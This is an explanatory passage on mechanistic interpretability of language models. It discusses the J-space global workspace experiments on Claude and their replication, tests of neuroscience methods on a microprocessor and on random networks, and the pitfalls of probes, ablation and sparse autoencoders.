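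Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. Replacement models can also mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* found in a toy network that these models can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps. That error would tend to hide a step such as Texas rather than invent one, and the experiment with California didn't depend on the graph alone.

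### Techniques in use in 2026

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups outside Anthropic have rebuilt circuit tracing, with open tools for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. But many studies still use simpler techniques. In 2026 studies, Ma and Rui combined probes with patching, Zahedi and colleagues combined steering with patching, and Han and colleagues relied on attribution patching. Sparse autoencoders remain common, although Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would put less effort into them, after linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did.

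Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, surveyed more than 200 papers and sorted the methods by whether they find the components responsible for a behaviour or change them. They criticise earlier surveys for treating interpretability as an observational science, and want researchers to use it to make models safer, more capable and more efficient. For these purposes, a probe or a steering direction can be useful even if nobody understands the whole computation.

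Newer methods translate activations into ordinary language. Researchers train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, usually starting from a copy of the model they want to study. According to Barez and colleagues, this tends to work better than starting from a different model, perhaps because the copy already represents things in the same way. The explanations sound clearer than a list of features but are harder to check. In one 2026 test, AI agents with such tools predicted a model's behaviour in changed circumstances no better than agents that had only read its transcripts. Researchers have used another new method, the Jacobian lens, to test a theory of consciousness inside a language model.

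## What happened when a theory of consciousness was tested inside a language model?

Global workspace theory is an attempt to explain why people can talk and reason about only a small part of what their brains do. For example, readers can report what a sentence means but not how they worked out its grammar. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain consists of many specialised systems that work in parallel, mostly without awareness, and a shared workspace that can hold very little at a time. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, because all the other systems can then use it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a neural version, in which neurons with long axons, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, amplify one representation and broadcast it to the rest of the cortex.

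In July 2026 a team at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that something similar had formed in Claude during training. The team first looked for representations that the model could put into words, then checked whether they had the other properties that the workspace has in the theory. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three assessments of the result, written at Anthropic's invitation. The first is by Dehaene and Naccache, the second is by researchers on AI consciousness, and the third is by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind.

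### The evidence in people

Much of the human evidence comes from stimuli that people only just notice. An experimenter might flash a word so briefly that someone sees it on some trials and misses it on others. The stimulus is the same each time, so differences in brain activity should be related to awareness. According to Dehaene and Naccache, a missed word causes a wave of activity in specialised areas that quickly dies away. When someone sees the word, activity rises abruptly after about 250 milliseconds, spreads to the prefrontal cortex and many other areas, and sustains itself. Dehaene and Naccache call this ignition. At the threshold of awareness, the response tends to be either strong or weak, with little in between.

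The theory also says the workspace has limited capacity. People counting passes in a ball game can miss someone in a gorilla suit walking through it, and people who have to respond to two signals in quick succession respond late to the second.

Researchers usually sort the trials by what people say they saw, so the late activity might reflect preparing a report rather than awareness itself. In 2021 Claire Sergent and colleagues found the same either-or pattern for faint sounds that listeners did not have to report, which counts against this explanation. The theory did less well in a larger test in 2025, when the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of this theory and of a rival, studied 256 people as they looked at pictures. The theory predicted a second ignition when a picture disappeared, and the consortium mostly did not find one. The prefrontal cortex also contained little information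 about some details that people could plainly see. The theory is influential, but neuroscientists have not settled whether it is right.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Since conscious thoughts are typically ones that people can report, Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They could have used the simplest readout, which applies the model's last step to an intermediate layer. But that assumes that every layer represents words in the same format as the last one. The Jacobian lens first translates the activations into the final format, in three steps:

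1. The researchers run a text through the model. They use gradients to calculate how a small change in each number of the residual stream at one layer would affect each number in the final layer, at the same token position and at all later ones. The result is a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix.
2. They average these tables over the token positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix *J* for each layer.
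3. To read an activation, they multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's usual last step.

As formulas, with *h* for the list of numbers at one position in the chosen layer:

*J* = average of ∂(final list at position *t*′) / ∂(*h* at position *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

*W* is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally does just before applying *W*. For a model the size of Gemma-3-4B, *J* has 2,560 × 2,560 entries per layer, or about 6.6 million.

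Averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from effects that occur in only one context. Suppose that adding one direction to the activations raises the score for "spider" by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 in three different texts. The average is 0.6, so the lens associates this direction with "spider". Another direction raises the score by 1.8 in a riddle about webs but lowers it by 0.9 in each of the other two texts. Its average is 0, so the lens does not associate it with "spider".

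*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares the simple readout with the Jacobian lens in Gemma-3-4B on the unfinished sentence "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the earlier layers shown, the simple readout gives possible next words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" replace it.

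The lens gives every token its own direction in each layer. A model has many more tokens than numbers in its residual stream, so every activation equals some mixture of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at once, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of activations that such mixtures can produce. The same units also carry everything else the model represents, so the J-space is not a separate part of the network. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. Meaningful words began to appear in the lens about 38% of the way through the layers. After about 92%, the lens mostly showed the next word of the output.

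### Thoughts that the model did not write down

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across several layers. When they asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Claude's output was just the copied sentence.

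Mentioning the subject in the prompt brought it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to think about it, which makes the result less impressive as evidence that the model can deliberately hold something in mind as a person does. Telling the model that the subject was irrelevant gave better evidence of control, because it kept the subject out much more often than a bare mention did. Telling the model not to think about the subject hardly helped keep it out. People also have trouble suppressing a thought when told to, as Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed in 1987 by asking them not to think about a white bear.

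When Claude tried to suppress a thought, "damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. Before the training that turned the model into an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%. Dehaene and Naccache see this as an early sign that the model monitors itself, which they consider a second requirement for consciousness. But the forbidden thought appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure.

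### Changing a step in the middle of a thought

The team swapped one concept for another to test whether the model uses the concepts that the lens shows. They measured how far the activations extended along the two concepts' directions, exchanged the two values and left the rest unchanged. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken concept produced the answer that fitted the new one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

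The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would be weak evidence about reasoning. So the team also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to have used "spider" before it reached "8".

They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. For this they found directions for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder:

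| What the researchers swapped | Model named the new item (among its top five outputs) | Model gave the new answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of the directions in the naming test and roughly 10–15% in the reasoning test. When the team swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space values constant, the success rate fell to zero in the naming test and 6% in the reasoning test. The naming result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions that affect what the model says. The reasoning result is more informative, because the formula doesn't require a model to use the same directions for steps it never states.

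A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. The team swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may not find the directions the model uses for them.

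### Spanish, French and an experiment nobody can do on people

One swap affected some uses of the same information but not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The pattern was similar across eight passages, although the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks.

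In another test, the relevant information entered the J-space only when the model needed it to answer a question. Claude can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires some record of how many characters each line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens. When the team asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. When the team replaced the forties with sixties in the J-space, Claude answered 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from F to S. The swap did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

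Dehaene and Naccache write that swapping the contents of consciousness "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Neuroscientists lack a way to find and control the neurons that represent a chosen concept in a person. They would also have to distinguish the neurons that make the idea of Spanish available for thought from those that process Spanish words. Because of these obstacles, the evidence from ignition is largely correlational. Ignition occurs when people become aware of something, but experimenters can't insert different content and see which abilities it affects.

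### Removing the J-space

The team also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token position across a range of layers, except those for the words the model was about to write. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge sentiment, recognise grammatical sentences, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a text about as well as before. It did worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Sonnet's performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

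Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic thinking, but the results don't fit that division perfectly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. But in the paper, performance on trivia questions also fell below Haiku's level, while multiple-choice questions about academic subjects were unaffected. Performance held up mostly on tasks that involve choosing from options or finding something in a text, and fell mostly on tasks that involve producing an answer from scratch. This difference could explain much of the pattern without reference to flexible thought, though not why performance fell so much more on two-step questions than on ordinary text prediction.

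The team cannot predict whether a new task will require the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" tasks in a language model could be defined as those that don't depend on the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. Tests borrowed from research on people avoid this problem because psychologists had already decided which tasks should require awareness.

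In one such test, from 1994, James Debner and Larry Jacoby briefly flashed a word, then showed people the beginning of a word and asked them to complete it as any word except the flashed one. When the flash was too short for people to notice the word properly, they used the forbidden word more often than people who had not been shown it. An unnoticed word can influence an answer, but people seem to need to be aware of the word to avoid using it.

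For Claude, the team wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up an iron tower. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. On 63 items the model normally got right, they removed the implied concept's direction early in the workspace layers, between 38% and 54% of the model's depth. The model could still name the implied country when asked, but when told to name a different one, it named the implied country about five times as often. Removing an unrelated concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. Removing the implied concept in later layers, between 75% and 92% of the model's depth, made the model less likely to say it under either instruction.

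Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test based on conditioning. People can learn to blink when a tone signals a puff of air to the eye. If the tone and the puff overlap, people can learn this without noticing the connection, but if a second or two separates them, they need to be aware of it. In the model's version, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that started with "violin" always ended with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction when there was a gap but not when the two words were adjacent.

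### How much does it resemble a workspace?

The first draft of the paper did not show ignition, and Dehaene and Naccache asked for a test. Gurnee and colleagues then took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", filled the blank with a blend of the initial lists of numbers for two countries, and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, they stayed close to those for one country until the blend reached a certain proportion, then switched abruptly to those for the other. Near that point, the responses to different sentences split into two groups, much as brain responses do at the threshold of awareness.

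The result is only partial evidence of ignition. Activations outside the J-space also became sharply divided, slightly later, so the sharp division may be a general property of the middle layers rather than a sign of entry into a workspace. The experiment also forced a choice between two strong alternatives, whereas in people ignition marks the difference between noticing a faint stimulus and missing it. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed showing a model images of increasing contrast, which would be a closer comparison.

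The capacity of the J-space is also uncertain. About 25 directions are typically active at once, compared with the three or four items that people can hold in working memory. But many of those directions stand for related words. When Claude was given a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the lens after it had read only the first few words, so the model was probably representing the category. With unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer.

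People usually do worse when they attempt two demanding tasks at once. Claude could think about citrus fruits and farm animals together without difficulty. But when it had to think about citrus fruits while doing mental arithmetic, the answer to the sum reached the top of the lens in 72% of trials, down from 95% when it did the sum alone. The two tasks rarely occupied the same token. This suggests that Claude's ability to do two tasks at once is limited, though less so than people's.

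A larger difference is that the brain's workspace depends on loops. Signals travel back and forth between areas, which keeps a thought active for as long as someone attends to it. A transformer has no loops between its layers. Its successive layers could partly serve the same purpose, and the model also reads back each token it writes, but a token can carry very little of a thought. Attention partly makes up for this by giving the model access to activations from earlier in the text, whereas people have no such access to their past brain states. A language model does nothing without input. Dehaene and Naccache note that it therefore can't reproduce the spontaneous brain activity that changes during sleep and anaesthesia.

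The lens misses some of what the model represents. It has directions only for single tokens, so "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". It also gives a list of words without showing how they are related. If "dog", "man" and "bite" all appear, a reader can't tell who bit whom. The team built an extension for longer words and used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality. But the extension sometimes skipped the intermediate steps and showed the answer too early.

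Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, argue that the evidence supports some claims better than others. They accept the most modest claim, that a model has a set of representations it can report and reason with. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how that affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace in the full sense of the theory, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

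Butlin and colleagues see signs of a stream but are not convinced. For example, representations used in arithmetic and in creative writing might both be reportable but have little to do with each other. The best evidence for shared mechanisms comes from a small group of attention heads, 1% of those in the workspace layers, that are especially good at copying J-space content from one token to another. In a separate experiment, the team added a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude identified the concept in up to 54% of trials, but in only 9% after the team disabled these heads. Disabling the same number of other heads did not reduce the rate. Butlin and colleagues reply that the heads might copy only parts of the J-space, or copy them imperfectly. They add that a method designed to find influential directions could be expected to find ones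 with wide effects. Nobody yet knows how information enters the J-space, and the team did not find separate modules like those in the theory.

None of these experiments can show whether Claude has subjective experiences, and the paper takes no position on it. When the team removed part of the J-space, Claude described its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language, but it described other people's experience that way too. Dehaene and Naccache think that once scientists can explain how a system makes information available to itself, no further mystery about experience will remain. But they stress that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. Butlin and colleagues consider the paper the strongest evidence of consciousness that interpretability has produced so far, but they remain highly uncertain, partly because experience might require living cells. Nanda says the paper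 did not change his mind much.

### Nanda's replication

Anthropic gave Nanda an early draft, and he repeated several of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They averaged over 25 texts because the original team had found that ten worked nearly as well as 1,000. Nanda concludes that the core claims also hold in this model, and that language models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results.

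The individual results were more mixed. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model said it was thinking of, and instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The tests with several languages and with spelling mistakes succeeded, but those with rhymes and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to mistakes by his team or to the weaker model. In two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. If the directions for France and Paris are similar, replacing France also partly replaces Paris, so the new answer doesn't show that the model reasoned in two steps. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. The best evidence that models use the J-space for multi-step reasoning therefore still comes from Claude, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

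Qwen's vocabulary contains Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, including "what does it mean". In a new finding, his team saw these tokens in the lens when the model read ambiguous sentences, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". When the researchers steered against the tokens, the model was more likely to miss the joke and praise the nutritional value of eggs. They call the result preliminary because steering can also disrupt a model in other ways.

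Nanda declined to judge whether the J-space resembles a global workspace, and called the resemblance the least interesting of the paper's main claims. He granted that the theory seems to have led the team to useful predictions, but warned that it is easy to read too much into such a match afterwards.

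## Does complete access bring understanding?

The experiments on Claude's J-space were possible because the researchers could read and change any activation. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examined how much neuroscientists would learn if they had such access to the systems they study. Jonas and Kording needed a complicated but fully understood system so that they could check their conclusions. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console.

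### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the connections between 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip as it started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

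Engineering students learn to explain such a chip by its parts. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on other parts, such as the registers that hold numbers and the unit that adds them. Each part is made of logic gates, and each gate of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard analyses of neuroscience would lead to this explanation.

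To imitate brain lesions, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether it still drew the first frame of each of three video games. Their 2016 preprint reports that 1,560 of the lesions stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one and the rest had no effect. The transistors that mattered to only one game carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that the game used while starting up and the others did not. A neuroscientist with these results might mistake some of them for Donkey Kong transistors, but the games differ in their programs, which are stored outside the chip.

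Jonas and Kording also counted a spike each time a transistor switched on, and looked for transistors whose spiking depended on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few clearly spiked more at some brightness levels than at others, much like neurons in the visual cortex. But the researchers knew that the five transistors they present had no direct role in setting the brightness. Spiking and brightness probably both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

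The wiring diagram did not reveal the design either. An algorithm for finding cell types in connectomes sorted the transistors in one region into several types, including one that controls the registers. The groups reflect real patterns in the wiring, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't explain how it carries out an instruction. Another method infers influence between regions by testing whether past activity in one helps predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and when it ran Donkey Kong, the method linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

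One reason for these failures is that starting a game uses much of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Another reason is that they analysed single transistors, averages over regions and a few patterns of activity across the whole chip, whereas the chip is built as a hierarchy of gates, adders and registers.

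One objection is that a chip is not a brain. Jonas and Kording agree that neurons have far more inputs than transistors, that brains do much more in parallel, and that evolution works differently from a team of engineers. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains, which are harder to study in most respects. The objection is strongest for the lesions. No game has its own location on the chip, which can run any program without changing its wiring. But a brain learns largely by changing its connections, so some skills may have their own locations there. The objection is weaker for the tuning results, because in any system two things can vary together without being directly connected.

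Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed testing the tools on a system closer to the brain. Artificial networks learn their tasks, add up weighted inputs as neurons do, and in some cases predict recorded brain activity. Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, because researchers who know the right answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. They can instead check a method by what she calls "experimentally-validated understanding", which means using the method to form a hypothesis, deriving a new experiment from it and seeing whether the prediction holds. If the prediction fails, they can't blame an unrecorded area, because they have recorded the whole network.

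Lindsay's team found units that responded only to certain objects but contributed nothing to object recognition. She also cites studies of artificial networks in which stronger selectivity for particular stimuli was associated with worse performance.

### Convincing results from untrained networks

A simpler check is to apply a method to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a dead salmon whose brain seemed to respond to photographs in an fMRI scanner. It collects cases where researchers obtained plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

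One of its own examples uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 film reviews and looked for activations related to whether a review was positive. Without correcting for multiple tests, they found many such activations. A probe trained on the same activations also classified the reviews better than chance.

Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations but not the probe's success. The probe succeeds because even a network with random weights gives each word its own list of numbers, and much of that information survives the random layers that follow. The probe can therefore learn that the numbers for "awful" go with bad reviews, even though the network has not computed the reviewer's opinion.

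The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If researchers repeat the whole analysis on *B* networks with random weights, they can calculate:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty networks are enough to get below 0.05. When the researchers applied this test to 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better.

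Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies of these models. They had another language model label the features and then use the labels to pick out the words that activated each feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. A random network can easily have a feature that is active for one particular word, so the labels were correct, but a high score doesn't show that the model learned the feature.

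Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. They fixed parts of it at random values, or allowed its feature directions to move only slightly from a random start:

| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Normal autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
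| Quality of the feature labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Even with the limit on movement, that version could have learned a good deal. Each direction had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach an overlap of 0.6 with some learned direction. That is a large overlap in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions hardly overlap at all.

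Their other experiment avoids this difficulty by using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They trained four designs of autoencoder on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a network's activations fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced them.

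Interventions don't remove the problem either. Some researchers propose an algorithm, match its steps to parts of a network, and swap activations between runs to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that this method can find a match even in random networks. The risk of a misleading match is greatest when the matching procedure is very flexible, because the procedure itself can then perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

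### Correct measurements, mistaken conclusions

Comparison with a random network can't catch every error, because a trained network may contain information that it doesn't use. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They chose the sentences so that certain grammatical properties, such as verb tense, didn't help with the task. Probes could still decode these properties. Much of the information came from the word representations the networks started with.

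Removing a component can also mislead researchers, because other components may make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer of a Google DeepMind model with seven billion weights in two ways: how much the layer's output directly raised the score of the model's chosen word, and how much that score fell when they replaced the output with activations from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. If other layers did not make up for the loss, the fall should be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input they might need.

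In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and the heads in layer 20 then contributed more. Some later feed-forward parts, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. Suppose a layer adds 3 to the score, and later layers add 2 more than usual when it is removed. The score then falls by only 1, so a researcher who relied on ablation would underestimate the layer's contribution by two thirds. People can also recover abilities after a stroke, but their brains need time to reorganise, whereas the model compensates within a single run, with its weights unchanged.

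In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text and found that the rest of the model compensated for the loss. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it sometimes exceeded the loss. It also varied widely between prompts, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every result.

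Intervening on a model can also mislead researchers about where to edit it. Kevin Meng and colleagues traced factual recall mainly to feed-forward parts in a model's early-middle layers, which suggested changing the weights there to edit a fact. Peter Hase and colleagues later tested this idea and found that the layers where tracing located a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit, and that edits elsewhere often worked as well or better. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) discuss this result in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* and suspect that researchers had identified a component without establishing what it does. They compare this with research on speech, where neurologists had long known which brain areas were involved but understood them better only after proposing specific steps for the areas to carry out.

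Sparse autoencoders pose a different problem, because training one twice can produce two different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting values. Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses features that a researcher would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

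The last obstacle is the number of possible experiments. To find the smallest set of units that is enough for some behaviour, a researcher may in the worst case have to test every combination. A network with *n* units has 2ⁿ combinations:

| Units | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 50 | about 1,000 trillion |
| 300 | about 10⁹⁰ |

The last number is larger than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a language model has millions of units. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proved that this kind of difficulty remains even if researchers overcome many other obstacles or settle for an approximate answer. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many questions that researchers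 ask about circuits. Most were infeasible to answer in general, but some more modest ones were not.

These proofs concern the hardest possible networks, and a trained network may be much easier to search. Practical methods also don't try every combination. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of locations in the network, so doubling the locations takes about four times as much computation. But these methods don't guarantee that the circuit they find is the smallest one or the only one.

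### Problems that both fields share

In *Trading places*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, the Harvard computational neuroscientist Samuel Gershman argues that neuroscience and machine learning have swapped aims. In his view, neuroscientists increasingly want to predict brain activity, while machine-learning researchers increasingly want to explain what causes a network's behaviour. He doubts that this swap will be enough for either field to understand its subject.

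His example of the difference is L-DOPA, a drug that relieves Parkinson's symptoms by increasing dopamine and can also cause headaches. A computer program might use the headaches to predict which patients will improve. But if those patients take a painkiller, the headaches go away and the improvement remains. For Gershman, a causal explanation is a prediction that still holds after such interventions, and researchers have to intervene to find out which predictions do.

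Interpretability researchers do intervene, but Gershman argues that they have adopted neuroscience's tools and the weaknesses of those tools. A complete account of a circuit may need an exponential number of interventions. An intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, and they can sometimes produce the same change in behaviour by altering weights outside that part. Summaries that reduce many units to a few dimensions may describe a network well on familiar data and fail on new data. He thinks these results should worry neuroscientists as much as AI researchers. He writes that neuroscientists have known about some of the problems since the microprocessor study and still use the same tools largely because they have no better ones.

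Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a more constructive lesson from the same history. They propose five principles for getting from an observation to a claim about a mechanism:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis that may be wrong.
2. Distinguish information that a system represents from information that it uses.
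3. Distinguish evidence that a component matters from evidence about what it does.
4. Distinguish what the components do from how they depend on each other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and training runs, then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

They add a "Principle 0", that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

Their example for the third principle comes from zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence one brain region involved in singing, the song breaks down immediately. When they destroy the same region, the song deteriorates but then recovers. The silencing experiment alone would suggest that the bird needs the region to sing, while a test long after the lesion would suggest that it doesn't. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive signals from the region, so its effect doesn't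 isolate what the region itself does. Silencing made the region look more important than it was, whereas McGrath and colleagues found that ablation made the model's layers look less important than they were.

The example for the fourth principle is a 2016 experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues on mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. Neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of the brain were active during this delay. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. It took both experiments to show that each side can hold the plan and that one can restore it in the other.

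Most of these distinctions are familiar in neuroscience, and Hu and colleagues present no new experiment. The principles are mainly useful for identifying which questions a study leaves unanswered. They are less useful for choosing an experiment to answer those questions or deciding when to stop investigating.

### Finding the mistakes

Complete access is still useful. It let researchers discover most of the errors described above in artificial networks. McGrath and colleagues, for example, saw a later layer compensating because they measured every layer before and after the ablation. Researchers can also repeat an analysis of a model from the beginning, compare the results with those from random networks, and test predictions about interventions that nobody has tried.

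In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, to separate reliable features from unreliable ones. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred either nearly always or almost never. This average is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study, perhaps partly because the autoencoders were smaller, since Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between smaller ones.

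The features that almost never recurred also mattered less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable features, because they were active less often, and still did much less damage. The unstable features more often stood for punctuation or fragments of words, and the stable ones for phrases and broader meanings. But the unstable features were not just noise, since those from different runs lay largely in the same region of activation space, much as two people can describe the same flat surface with different pairs of axes. The researchers then built new autoencoders mainly from recurring features, and these reproduced the activations about as well as ordinary ones.

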